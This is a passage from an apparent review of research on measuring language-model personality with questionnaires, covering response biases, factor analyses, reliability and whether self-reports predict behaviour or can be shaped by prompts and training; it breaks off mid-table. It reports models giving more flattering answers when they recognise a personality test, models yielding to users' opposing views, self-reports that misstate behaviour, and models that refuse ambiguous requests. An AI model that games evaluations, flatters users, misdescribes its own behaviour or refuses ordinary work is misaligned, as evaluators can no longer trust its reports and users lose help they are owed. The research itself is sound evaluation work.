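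One explanation is that translation can change an item's meaning, just as the German *temperamentvoll* means something different from the English "temperamental". If the Chinese items are harder to agree with than the English ones, the model's score will fall even if its character hasn't changed. Another explanation is that Chinese text prompts the model to answer more like a Chinese speaker.

Some evidence suggests that models have learned differences of this kind. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answer a ten-item inventory as Americans or South Koreans, in English or Korean. GPT-4 reproduced the differences between the two countries on all five traits, though its average ratings were too high and varied less than people's. But the study told those models whom to simulate, and we can't tell from GPT-4o's two openness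 scores whether translation or imitation explains the difference between them. Scores from bilingual people who took both versions would be a useful comparison.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

A more basic check is whether a model that agrees with "I am extraverted" disagrees with "I am introverted". Sühr and colleagues gave three models the 50-item IPIP Big Five Markers, a short inventory for which they had answers from about a million people. After reversing the ratings on reverse-keyed items, they computed

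agreement bias = average of the ordinary items − average of the reverse-keyed items

Someone who rates both statements 4 scores 4 on the first and 6 − 4 = 2 on the second, which is reverse-scored, and the difference is a bias of 2. People's biases averaged close to zero. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of 1.5. GPT-4's bias was higher than 89 percent of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

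Three models are too few to say much about models in general. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared them with 20,993 people. They treated each model as one respondent and described every rating with this equation:

rating = midpoint + direction × (trait − midpoint) + bias + error

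The direction is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a five-point scale, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones, before any recoding. A respondent with a neutral trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both.

Now compare many respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with higher averages on the ordinary items have lower averages on the reverse-keyed items, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the two averages rise and fall together and the correlation is positive. The share of the variance due to bias, leaving error aside, is

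bias share = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9 percent of the variance in people and 84 percent in models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variance in people and 81 to 90 percent in models.

Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items. Leaving these models out reduced the correlations but didn't make any negative. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so the bias wasn't just a habit of saying yes. Among open-weight models, it declined only weakly with model size. Ten commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, were less biased. The size of their bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

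This kind of bias can also make a model's answers look reliable. Meyer and colleagues looked at 29 scales and tasks, including tests of risk-taking. The more evenly a test balanced ordinary and reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 tests. When nearly all the items were keyed the same way, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests, the average correlation between items was around zero. People showed the same pattern much more weakly, with a correlation of −0.41.

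The bias shares are based on variance between models, so they can't rule out a trait level that nearly all models have in common. But in this sample the estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint, unlike the default profiles of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Most of the 56 models were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters, which may partly explain this difference.

### Flattering answers

Social desirability bias is a separate problem from the tendency to agree. A respondent with this bias agrees with "I keep my promises" and disagrees with "I get upset easily", so the answers look consistent. In the equation above, this bias would count as part of the trait, and balancing the items wouldn't remove it.

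Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a way to make this visible. They gave models a 100-item Big Five inventory in batches, each in a new conversation, and varied the number of items per batch. GPT-4's scores depended heavily on that number:

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
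|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on every trait moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Going from one item to ten produced shifts of 1.06 in GPT-4, 0.98 in Llama 3 and 0.62 in Claude 3 Opus, but only 0.18 in Llama 2. Random item orders and paraphrases made little difference.

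Salecha and colleagues think the models infer that they are taking a personality test. When shown five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items, even when the prompt contained only one item. Agreement bias can't fully explain the shift. When the researchers reversed every item, simply agreeing more would have made GPT-4's answers less flattering, but they still shifted in the flattering direction, though only about half as much.

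GPT-4's default profile depends partly on how many questions the researcher asks at once, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model was trying to look good. Its single-item scores are mostly near 3, as they would be for a model that picks the neutral option when it has little context. Mentioning a personality test may lead it to answer as a definite character, and the character it learned in training happens to be likeable.

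### Looking for the five factors

If an inventory measures the same traits in models as in people, the models' answers should correlate with one another in a similar pattern to people's answers. Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each playing 100 characters with short biographies. In human data, the items for each trait load mainly on one factor, and reverse-keyed items have loadings of the opposite sign. None of the models reproduced this pattern, though GPT-4 came closest.

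They also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a preset assignment of items to factors reproduces the correlations between items. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, should reach about 0.95. With five factors and all 60 items, GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best. Human answers to another Big Five inventory reached only 0.71, so this simple arrangement doesn't fit people well either. Adding facets and a factor for a general tendency to agree brings human BFI-2 data to an acceptable fit or close to it. With the language models' data, that calculation never reached a solution.

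The language models' answers fitted the factor model so poorly that Sühr and colleagues couldn't run a formal test of measurement invariance. Even so, average alpha, a measure of internal consistency, reached 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2.

The biographies might partly explain this result. Many say little more than that someone is vegan, does yoga and works in marketing. If 100 such characters don't differ in five independent ways, their answers wouldn't show five factors even if the model played each one perfectly.

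In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) tested three GPT models without giving them biographies. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each model, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and compared them with answers from 365 people in the UK. The questionnaires were the HEXACO-60, which measures honesty-humility and five traits broadly similar to the Big Five, and a 42-item test of dark traits.

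GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark-trait test, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers had too little shared structure to justify a factor analysis. On the HEXACO, the confirmatory analysis reached no solution for GPT-4, and for GPT-3.5 it gave factor correlations above 1, which are impossible. The human data fitted only moderately well, but an exploratory analysis of these data grouped most items sensibly.

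This result is good evidence against treating repeated runs of a model as a crowd of different people, but weaker evidence that models lack traits. The runs differ only because of random token choices at various temperatures, and there is no particular reason to expect those differences to group into six traits. If one person filled in the HEXACO 400 times in a row, the variation in their answers probably wouldn't group that way either.

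Comparing different models is a closer parallel to comparing different people. Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models and found that four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, compared with an average of 0.19 among the Berkeley students. This could happen if some models have a stronger general tendency than others to give flattering answers. Poorly suited items are a less likely cause, because Zierahn and colleagues first checked the content of five inventories and used the one that did best. They found that the original human items weren't suitable for models but that adapted ones could be.

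### How scores can be reliable and unstable at once

GPT-4o's alphas reached 0.97 in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, while Tosato and colleagues report persistent instability. Both results can be correct, because reliability depends on how much the respondents differ as well as on how much each one's answers vary. For repeated tests,

reliability = variance between respondents / (variance between respondents + variance between repetitions)

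Suppose every respondent's score varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the respondents are 50 characters whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, reliability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88. If they are the default personas of several models, whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.15, reliability is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.09) = 0.20, even though each respondent's score is just as stable.

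Alpha similarly depends on the respondents. A shy character and an outgoing one answer dozens of extraversion items differently, which makes those items correlate strongly. Without characters, there is little variation to correlate, as Sühr and colleagues found when most of their models' answers stopped varying. Serapio-García and colleagues also used fresh prompts, which rules out the order effects that PERSIST measured.

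### Whose personality is it?

Most of these studies speak of "the model's" personality, but their respondents are very different things.

| Study | Respondents | Source of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 simulated people, all played by one model | biographies and wording |
| Tosato and colleagues | one persona of one model, tested 250 times | item order |
| Peereboom and colleagues | about 400 runs of one model | random token choices |
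| Meyer and colleagues | 56 models | differences between models |

Serapio-García and colleagues' high reliability belongs to the characters in the biographies. The same model could play someone quite different in the next prompt.

Peereboom and colleagues describe two ways to think about a model that answers without a biography. It may resemble a population, with each answer coming from a different member, because it learned from text by countless people. Or it may resemble one average individual, in which case researchers can't validate a test on that model alone, because validation needs many respondents. Meyer and colleagues treat each model as an individual for the practical reason that most users get its default behaviour. They still consider it an open question what a "model individual" is.

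The default persona seems the best candidate for what could be called a model's own personality, but its score depends on the model, prompt and language together, so researchers should report all three. Comparisons with people need more caution. GPT-5 scores well above the human average on conscientiousness, which shows only that it rates itself higher on these items than most people do. Calling it more conscientious than most people assumes measurement invariance, which nobody has demonstrated between people and models.

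Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the tests or the models are at fault. An item such as "I like to go to parties" assumes the respondent has a body and a social life, so models might have stable dispositions that a questionnaire written for people can't detect. They describe an alternative in which models rate more than 100,000 words and a statistical analysis separates the ratings that models share, each model's general tendency towards one end of the scale, and its own reactions to particular words. Only the last of these would count as a model's own profile, and there is no reason to expect those reactions to sort into five traits.

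## Do a model's personality scores predict what it does?

A questionnaire that doesn't measure human extraversion in a language model could still be useful if its scores predict what the model does. A company could then look for unwanted behaviour with a few dozen questions instead of thousands of trial conversations. Researchers have tested this by giving models both questionnaires and tasks. So far, Big Five scores mostly haven't predicted what the models do.

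### Four behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models took the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. In separate conversations, they did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

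- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- Implicit bias: the model matches words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups, and the score measures how far its choices follow stereotypes.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions, some of them about things that don't exist, and states how confident it is. It then reviews its answer and states its confidence again.
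- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then sees the same dilemma along with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it switches to the user's side.

Han and colleagues ran the full set of tests on each model 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. They then checked whether each trait was related to each behaviour, and whether the relationship ran in the same direction as in people. For example, more extraverted people tend to take more risks, and people with more self-regulation tend to stereotype less.

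About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If scores and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5 percent of the links should have been significant, so the scores may well have carried some information. But if the links match the human direction only about as often as chance, we can't use research on people to infer what a model's high score means for its behaviour.

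The largest models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, the direction matched the human one 64 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen3 figure was clearly above chance, and one such result among 12 models could easily be luck.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. They then used logistic regression to predict, from a model's scores, whether the agreeable persona had been in the prompt. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient was β = 3.95, which means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The persona was obvious from the models' self-reports but almost undetectable from whether they gave in to the user.

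The researchers wrote the persona in three ways, and β for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across them, with some of the effects significant. The persona may therefore have made models slightly more sycophantic, but this change was tiny compared with the change in how they described themselves. Similarly, a persona with strong self-regulation raised self-reported self-regulation but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

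Sycophancy is also a debatable test of agreeableness. Han and colleagues cite research that connects the two in people, but agreeableness is mainly about warmth and trust, not submissiveness. A warm character can keep its view on a moral dilemma when a user disagrees.

### Asking about a specific act

In people, a question about a specific act predicts that act better than a broad trait does. Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that includes all seven researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether the same is true of models. They wrote new questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, people's deliberate acts follow from their intentions, and an intention depends on three things:

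- attitude, meaning whether the person thinks the act is a good idea
- subjective norm, the social pressure that the person feels to do it
- perceived behavioural control, meaning whether the person feels able to do it.

Items in this tradition name the act, its target, the situation and the time. In one item for the card game, the model rates the statement "I intend to flip cards carefully" as it applies to risky decisions in that game. The BFI's items leave out the situation by design.

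The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on the same four kinds of task. Each task had two questionnaires about opposite policies. For sycophancy, one was about relying on independent judgment and the other about deferring when uncertain. Each model took both questionnaires under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 pairs of scores and behaviours. The researchers then correlated the scores with the behaviours within each model.

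The questionnaire and the task were first put in the same conversation, so the model could see its own ratings while it did the task. The prompt contained no instruction to be consistent. The average correlation between ratings and behaviour was 0.25 across all four tasks and 0.40 without the implicit-bias task. For comparison, people's intentions correlate with their behaviour at around 0.47.

The implicit-bias task makes so much difference because its correlation was −0.59: a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped choices. Kocielnik and colleagues expected the task to behave differently, since the theory covers only deliberate acts and some people who try hard to suppress a bias end up showing more of it. That is a reasonable argument for reporting the task separately. But what people say about their biases usually has a weak positive correlation with their results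 on such tests, so the strong negative correlation in models doesn't simply reproduce the human pattern. Both the 0.25 and the 0.40 are therefore relevant to how well these questionnaires predict behaviour in general.

The average correlation also varied widely between models, even those from the same company. It was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The Big Five did much worse under the same conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues chose two relevant traits for each task, such as agreeableness and neuroticism for sycophancy, which made 88 tests across the 11 models. Three of the 88 correlations were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three ran in the expected direction.

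### Moving the task to a new conversation

One explanation for the correlation of 0.40 is that answering the questionnaire affects the model's later behaviour. Suppose a model has just given the highest rating to a statement about relying on its own judgment. When a user then disagrees with it about a dilemma, standing firm is an obvious way to continue the text. The scores and the behaviour agree because the model is following its earlier answer, which works like a mild instruction.

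To check for this, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the task in a new conversation, without the questionnaire. The table shows correlations averaged over the models. The last column is the correlation between a model's behaviour in the shared conversation and its behaviour in the separate one.

| Task | Scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
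|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-ratings and behaviour vanished when the questionnaire and the dilemma were in separate conversations. The models rated themselves fairly similarly in both setups, with a correlation of 0.59, but behaved differently. They almost never gave in to the user when the dilemma followed the questionnaire about independent judgment in the same conversation, but several of them gave in 75 to 100 percent of the time when it came in a new one. A safety test that asks a model about sycophancy and then measures it in the same chat could therefore make the model look far less sycophantic than it will be with users.

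Most of the link remained for honesty, which suggests that some models have a fairly stable way of stating confidence and that their self-reports partly reflect it. Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because one of their checks required the two honesty questionnaires to be true opposites, and they weren't. For implicit bias, the link remained strong and negative. The team suspects that training has changed what models write about bias more than their underlying associations.

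Averaged over tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the only model that beat chance in the study by Han and colleagues, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. That study also used separate conversations, though with different questionnaires, so Qwen3 235B's result there looks even more like luck.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 character descriptions in place of the small changes in settings, none of the nine models that had lost the link regained it. Self-reports did usually become more consistent between conversations.

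### Could a real link have gone unnoticed?

Personality traits don't predict single acts well in people either, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. If the correlations were the same in models, most small studies would fail to detect them.

Correlations as large as those found in humans should still have produced several significant results in the 88 tests. With 54 observations, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.20 in every case, about 30 percent of the tests would reach that level by chance, so around 27 of the 88 should have been significant in the expected direction, but Kocielnik and colleagues found only one. This calculation treats the 54 observations as independent, which they aren't quite, but the gap is large.

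A more serious objection is that a correlation needs real variation in the trait, and each correlation in these experiments compares a model with itself under slightly different temperatures, seeds and system prompts. A new random seed, for example, shouldn't make a model much more or less extraverted. If the trait hardly changes, the differences in scores are mostly noise, which can't predict behavior.

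A standard formula shows how much this could matter:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the behaviour)

Low reliability could reduce a true correlation of 0.20 to an observed correlation of about 0.06 (0.20 × √0.08). This calculation assumes a reliability of 0.20 for the personality scores, because the model's trait barely changes from one setting to the next, and 0.40 for behaviour, which was only moderately repeatable in the card game and the honesty task. The best Big Five traits in the study had average correlations of 0.06 to 0.07 on the card game, honesty and sycophancy.

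Kocielnik and colleagues anticipated this problem, but their answer isn't fully convincing. They show that Big Five scores covered a reasonable part of the scale and separated the models well, but that is variation between models, whereas the correlations are within a single model. The alphas they report averaged between 0.61 and 0.72 for four traits but only 0.24 for extraversion, mainly because GPT-4o mini gave nearly constant answers. Acceptable alphas indicate that the items moved together from one setting to the next, which could be because of the trait or because earlier answers influenced later ones in the same questionnaire.

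The comparison with the Theory of Planned Behavior is also somewhat uneven, because the questionnaires for that theory came in two opposing versions. This gave their scores a source of variation that a single Big Five inventory doesn't have.

So the 88 tests are weaker evidence against the Big Five than they seem. The agreeable persona in *The Personality Illusion* is better evidence, because it changed self-reported agreeableness a lot but sycophancy very little. That experiment covered only one of the Big Five and one behaviour, though. Researchers can also compare many models with one another, as psychologists compare people. Kocielnik and colleagues write that models with different self-reports also tended to behave differently, and that self-reports could help a developer choose between models.

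### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-reports with their behaviour without using human questionnaires. If Big Five scores fail to predict a chatbot's behaviour, the reason could be that they measure the wrong traits for a chatbot, and questions about refusals and unwanted disclaimers might predict its behaviour better than questions about parties.

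Contreras began with 12 tendencies that research on AI safety and evaluation describes as varying between models, such as flattering users, hedging, apologizing and refusing harmless requests. For each, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with four possible responses, making 300 items. One statement about long-windedness was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half the statements were reverse-keyed. Contreras avoided wording about feelings because a model can more plausibly report what it tends to do than what it enjoys.

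Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors, which didn't match the 12 starting categories or the Big Five. With so many items and only 25 models, a factor analysis could easily produce an accidental result. But the same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and they mostly remained when Contreras removed one developer's models at a time. The exception was verbosity, which changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. Alphas were between 0.93 and 0.97.

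To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave models an opportunity to show each tendency. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, invites strong opinions but doesn't require them. Each model answered each request five times, producing 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses on the five factors. Three AI models rated the full set, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models.

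| Factor | What a high scorer does | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, gives structured answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays within the request, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | acts cautiously, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | gives original, confident opinions | 0.10 | 0.55 |
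| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The people and the AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, so the models visibly differed. The models' self-reports barely predicted those differences. The failure was clearest for guardedness, the factor with the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, but people found it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little less guarded than average, but people found it much more guarded than average.

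Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, about 71 percent of the highest value possible with such noisy ratings. But self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, so it seems to be related more to padding, such as offers of further help, than to length.

This design avoids both earlier objections, because the models differed and each model's behaviour score was an average over many responses, not a single act. With only 25 models, though, a single correlation would need to be about 0.40 to reach significance, and the plausible range for responsiveness alone runs from −0.21 to 0.46. The average over all five factors is more precise, with a range of −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate link overall. Kocielnik and colleagues' optimism about choosing between models therefore looks premature.

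The reason for the gap is less clear. Contreras suggests that training has taught models to describe themselves as a certain kind of helpful assistant without making them behave that way. The format may also matter. The 60 multiple-choice scenarios covered the same tendencies as the rated statements, yet the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Since the models' self-descriptions didn't carry over from rating scales to scenarios, it isn't surprising that they don't carry over to ordinary chat.

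The study also suggests that checking a questionnaire with AI judges alone can mislead researchers. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings, so a researcher with no human raters would have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04) and comes from a single test, so the result needs replicating.

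### Scoring the answers instead

If self-reports don't predict how a model writes, researchers can skip them and measure the writing. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduced a toolkit for this. In one of its examples, several models correctly explained what HTTP stands for, so they would all get the same mark on a test of knowledge. But the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT used more bold type and emojis than the version OpenAI offers to programmers, and a Gemini model wrote more and formatted its answer differently.

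Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released AA-PersonalityBench in October 2026. This benchmark also scores the style of a model's answers rather than asking the model to describe itself.

This approach avoids the problem that Contreras found, because it does not rely on a self-description that could be wrong. It also measures what users notice. However, "personality" here means a set of writing habits, which may not form traits or extend beyond writing. A score for warmth or emoji use may predict the tone of the next answer very well without predicting whether the model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. That would need a separate test, as it does with a questionnaire.

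### Predicting style and predicting decisions

These results are compatible with those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who found a strong match between models' test scores and the personality that readers would infer from status updates the models wrote. The results seem to conflict only because the studies differ in two respects.

One difference is where the variation comes from. In the status-update experiment, the researchers gave the model a personality description, such as extremely extraverted, and used the same description in the prompts for the questionnaire and the writing task. A model that follows this description will rate itself as outgoing and write outgoing posts, so the scores match the posts because both follow the prompt. Contreras gave the models no character, so the prompt could not produce a match between scores and behavior, and there was barely any.

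The other difference is between style and decisions. Han and colleagues also put a persona before both the questionnaire and the task, and behaviour on the task hardly changed. A description such as "friendly and talkative" practically supplies the words for a status update, but it gives much less guidance on whether to turn over a twelfth card. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly accept that personas reliably change the text a model produces, but they found no sign that this extends to choices made in a separate conversation.

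The Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz study also fits this account, although its models had no assigned character. Readers' impressions of the models' writing broadly matched the models' flattering self-descriptions. That match reflects how models in general differ from people. Contreras compared models with one another, and a trait that all 25 share can't produce a correlation across them, however obvious it is to readers.

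A developer who writes a persona into a system prompt can therefore use a questionnaire to check whether the model has adopted the persona, and can expect the tone of its replies to match. But the developer has to test directly whether the model gives in to a user who is wrong or takes risks with someone's money, using conversations that don't contain the questionnaire.

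## How do prompts and training set a chosen personality?

Shaping means setting a personality trait to a chosen level. A system prompt that only tells a model to be outgoing leaves that level unspecified. Researchers have tried to set it with graded adjectives, with numbers and by training the model. Pushing a trait to an extreme is fairly easy, but it is harder to get a moderate level or to change one trait without changing the other four.

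### Nine levels of adjectives

Serapio-García and colleagues built their shaping prompts from words that psychologists already used to describe the traits. They started from a list of 70 adjectives by Lewis Goldberg and had a psychometrician fill the gaps, which brought the list to 104 adjectives, or 52 pairs of opposites such as "silent" and "talkative". Qualifiers turn each pair into a scale with nine steps: extremely silent, very silent, silent, a bit silent, neither silent nor talkative, and then the same qualifiers in reverse order up to extremely talkative.

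Here is a prompt for the second-lowest level of extraversion, in paraphrase:

> Answer as the person described here would. You garden, take photographs and bake pies. You are very introverted, very silent, very timid, very unassertive, very inactive, very unenergetic and very unadventurous. How accurately does the statement "You are the life of the party" describe you, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate)?

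Five traits at nine levels make 45 settings. The researchers paired each setting with each of the 50 biographies from their validity tests, so each of 12 models took the 300-item IPIP-NEO 2,250 times.

They compared the requested level with the resulting score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a higher request always produces a higher score. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was at least 0.80 in 11 of the 12 models and about 0.75 in the other, Llama 2-Chat 7B.

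However, a rank correlation doesn't measure how much the scores rise. Mistral 7B Instruct was among the 11, although its median score rose by only 0.78 points on average between the lowest and highest requests. GPT-4o's median extraversion rose from 1.02 to 4.90, almost the whole scale.

The researchers then set all five traits at once, each either extremely low or extremely high, which gives 32 combinations. The table shows how far the median score moved between the lowest and highest requests, averaged over the traits. The largest possible movement is 4 points.

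| Model | One trait set | All five set |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 |

Setting all five traits at once reduced control over them in every model, and the weaker models lost most of it. Extraversion often remained the easiest trait to control. In GPT-4o mini, it moved by 3.42 points, compared with 1.45 for conscientiousness. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that small models can't follow so many instructions at once. Some combinations are also hard to play, such as a character who is both extremely bold (high extraversion) and extremely anxious (high neuroticism), and a middling score may be a reasonable response to a contradictory description.

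### From test answers to status updates

The questionnaire is an easy test of shaping, because a model told that it is "extremely talkative" has to do little more than repeat its prompt to agree that it talks a lot. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore had four models write social media updates from the same 2,250 descriptions, on topics such as work, family and romance. They asked three of the models for about 1.1 million updates each and Flan-PaLM 540B for 225,000. Apply Magic Sauce, a program developed on real people's social media posts, then estimated the writer's personality from the text.

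Shaping worked here too. The rank correlation between the requested trait level and the level estimated from the text averaged between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. The lowest single correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

The researchers also correlated the questionnaire scores with the estimates from the text. The average was 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people, and they conclude that the test accurately predicts personality in the model's writing. As explained earlier, though, the scores and the updates both follow the same description in the prompt. In these four models, the requested level correlated at about 0.95 with the test score and about 0.77 with the text. If the request were the only link between the two, they should correlate at roughly 0.95 × 0.77 = 0.73. The observed 0.67 leaves nothing for a trait of the model's own to explain. (This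 is only a rough check, because the 0.67 also covers prompts that targeted other traits.)

The comparison with people is misleading for the same reason, since people aren't given a list of adjectives before they fill in a questionnaire and write a post. To test whether scores predict writing, a study would need to hold the description constant and check whether the remaining differences in scores still matched differences in the writing.

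A prompt can also bring in more than the trait it is meant to set. Some of the low-openness updates expressed conservative political views. The model may have been following its prompt, which describes the writer as "socially conservative", as well as unintelligent and unsophisticated. Serapio-García and colleagues mention the views as a possible sign of bias in the training data.

### Numbers in the prompt

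Adjectives give at most nine levels of intensity. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, use numbers instead. Their Big5-Scaler prompts define each trait, describe the related behaviour and give a score, such as 70 out of 100. *SAC* (2025) describes another way to control intensity, for 16 narrower traits.

Cho and Cheong varied the requested level of one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, kept the others at 50 and gave each model two questionnaires. In Mistral and Phi-4 models, the correlation between requested level and score was above 0.8 for every trait. Llama 3 8B was erratic. With the shortest prompt, its correlation for openness on one questionnaire was −0.24.

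More detail in the prompt didn't generally help. The most accurate combination was Phi-4 with the short prompt and a 10-point scale. The models apparently couldn't make much use of finer distinctions, such as between 70 and 73.

Alpaca 7B, an older model, scored lower on neuroticism when the prompt asked for the maximum (2.73) than with no personality prompt (3.01). In the three newer models Cho and Cheong tested, neuroticism followed the requested number closely, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.99. A weakness of Alpaca is therefore a likelier explanation than the one they suspect, which is that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety and anger.

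Cho and Cheong also tried to make models copy real people. Seventeen graduate students took the 120-item IPIP-NEO, and then models took it with each student's scores in the prompt. The typical error was about 1.8, which they compare with about 2.0 for random scores. If those figures are on the usual five-point scale, the result is poor, because guessing 3 for everyone would typically be wrong by about 1 with normal human scores, and never by more than 2.

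### Training on dialogues

Many persona prompts borrow lines from questionnaires, such as "You are the life of the party". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *BIG5-CHAT* (ACL 2025) that this makes a questionnaire a poor check on the result. They wanted models to learn from how people with different personalities write.

No large collection of conversations labelled with personality scores existed, so researchers made one. They trained five expert versions of Llama 3 8B, one per trait, to write like high or low scorers, using 846,304 Facebook posts paired with their authors' Big Five scores. Then they took 10,000 everyday scenarios from SODA, a set of dialogues written by GPT-3.5, kept the first speaker's line, and generated new replies for the second speaker.

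An ordinary model and an expert wrote each reply together. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Li and colleagues added the two models' logits:

combined logit = ordinary model's logit + γ × expert's logit

The number γ sets the expert's influence. Suppose the ordinary model gives "party" and "book" the same logit, the extraverted expert gives "party" a logit 2 points higher than "book", and γ is 0.5. The combined logit for "party" is then 1 point higher, which makes "party" about 2.7 (e¹) times as probable as "book". The ordinary model keeps the reply relevant, while the expert shifts the word choice toward the trait. Generating one high and one low reply for each of the five traits produced 100,000 short dialogues.

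To check the experts, the researchers trained a classifier to tell high scorers' text from low scorers'. It identified the intended level in 80 percent of the experts' posts and 59 percent of posts by a prompted GPT-4o mini, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The comparison favours the experts, though, because the classifier was trained on the same Facebook data as they were.

Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the replies that show the desired level. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the high and low replies to the same line to make the desired one more probable relative to the other. The table gives average questionnaire scores when the researchers asked for a high level and a low level.

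| Model and test | Prompt only | Supervised | DPO |
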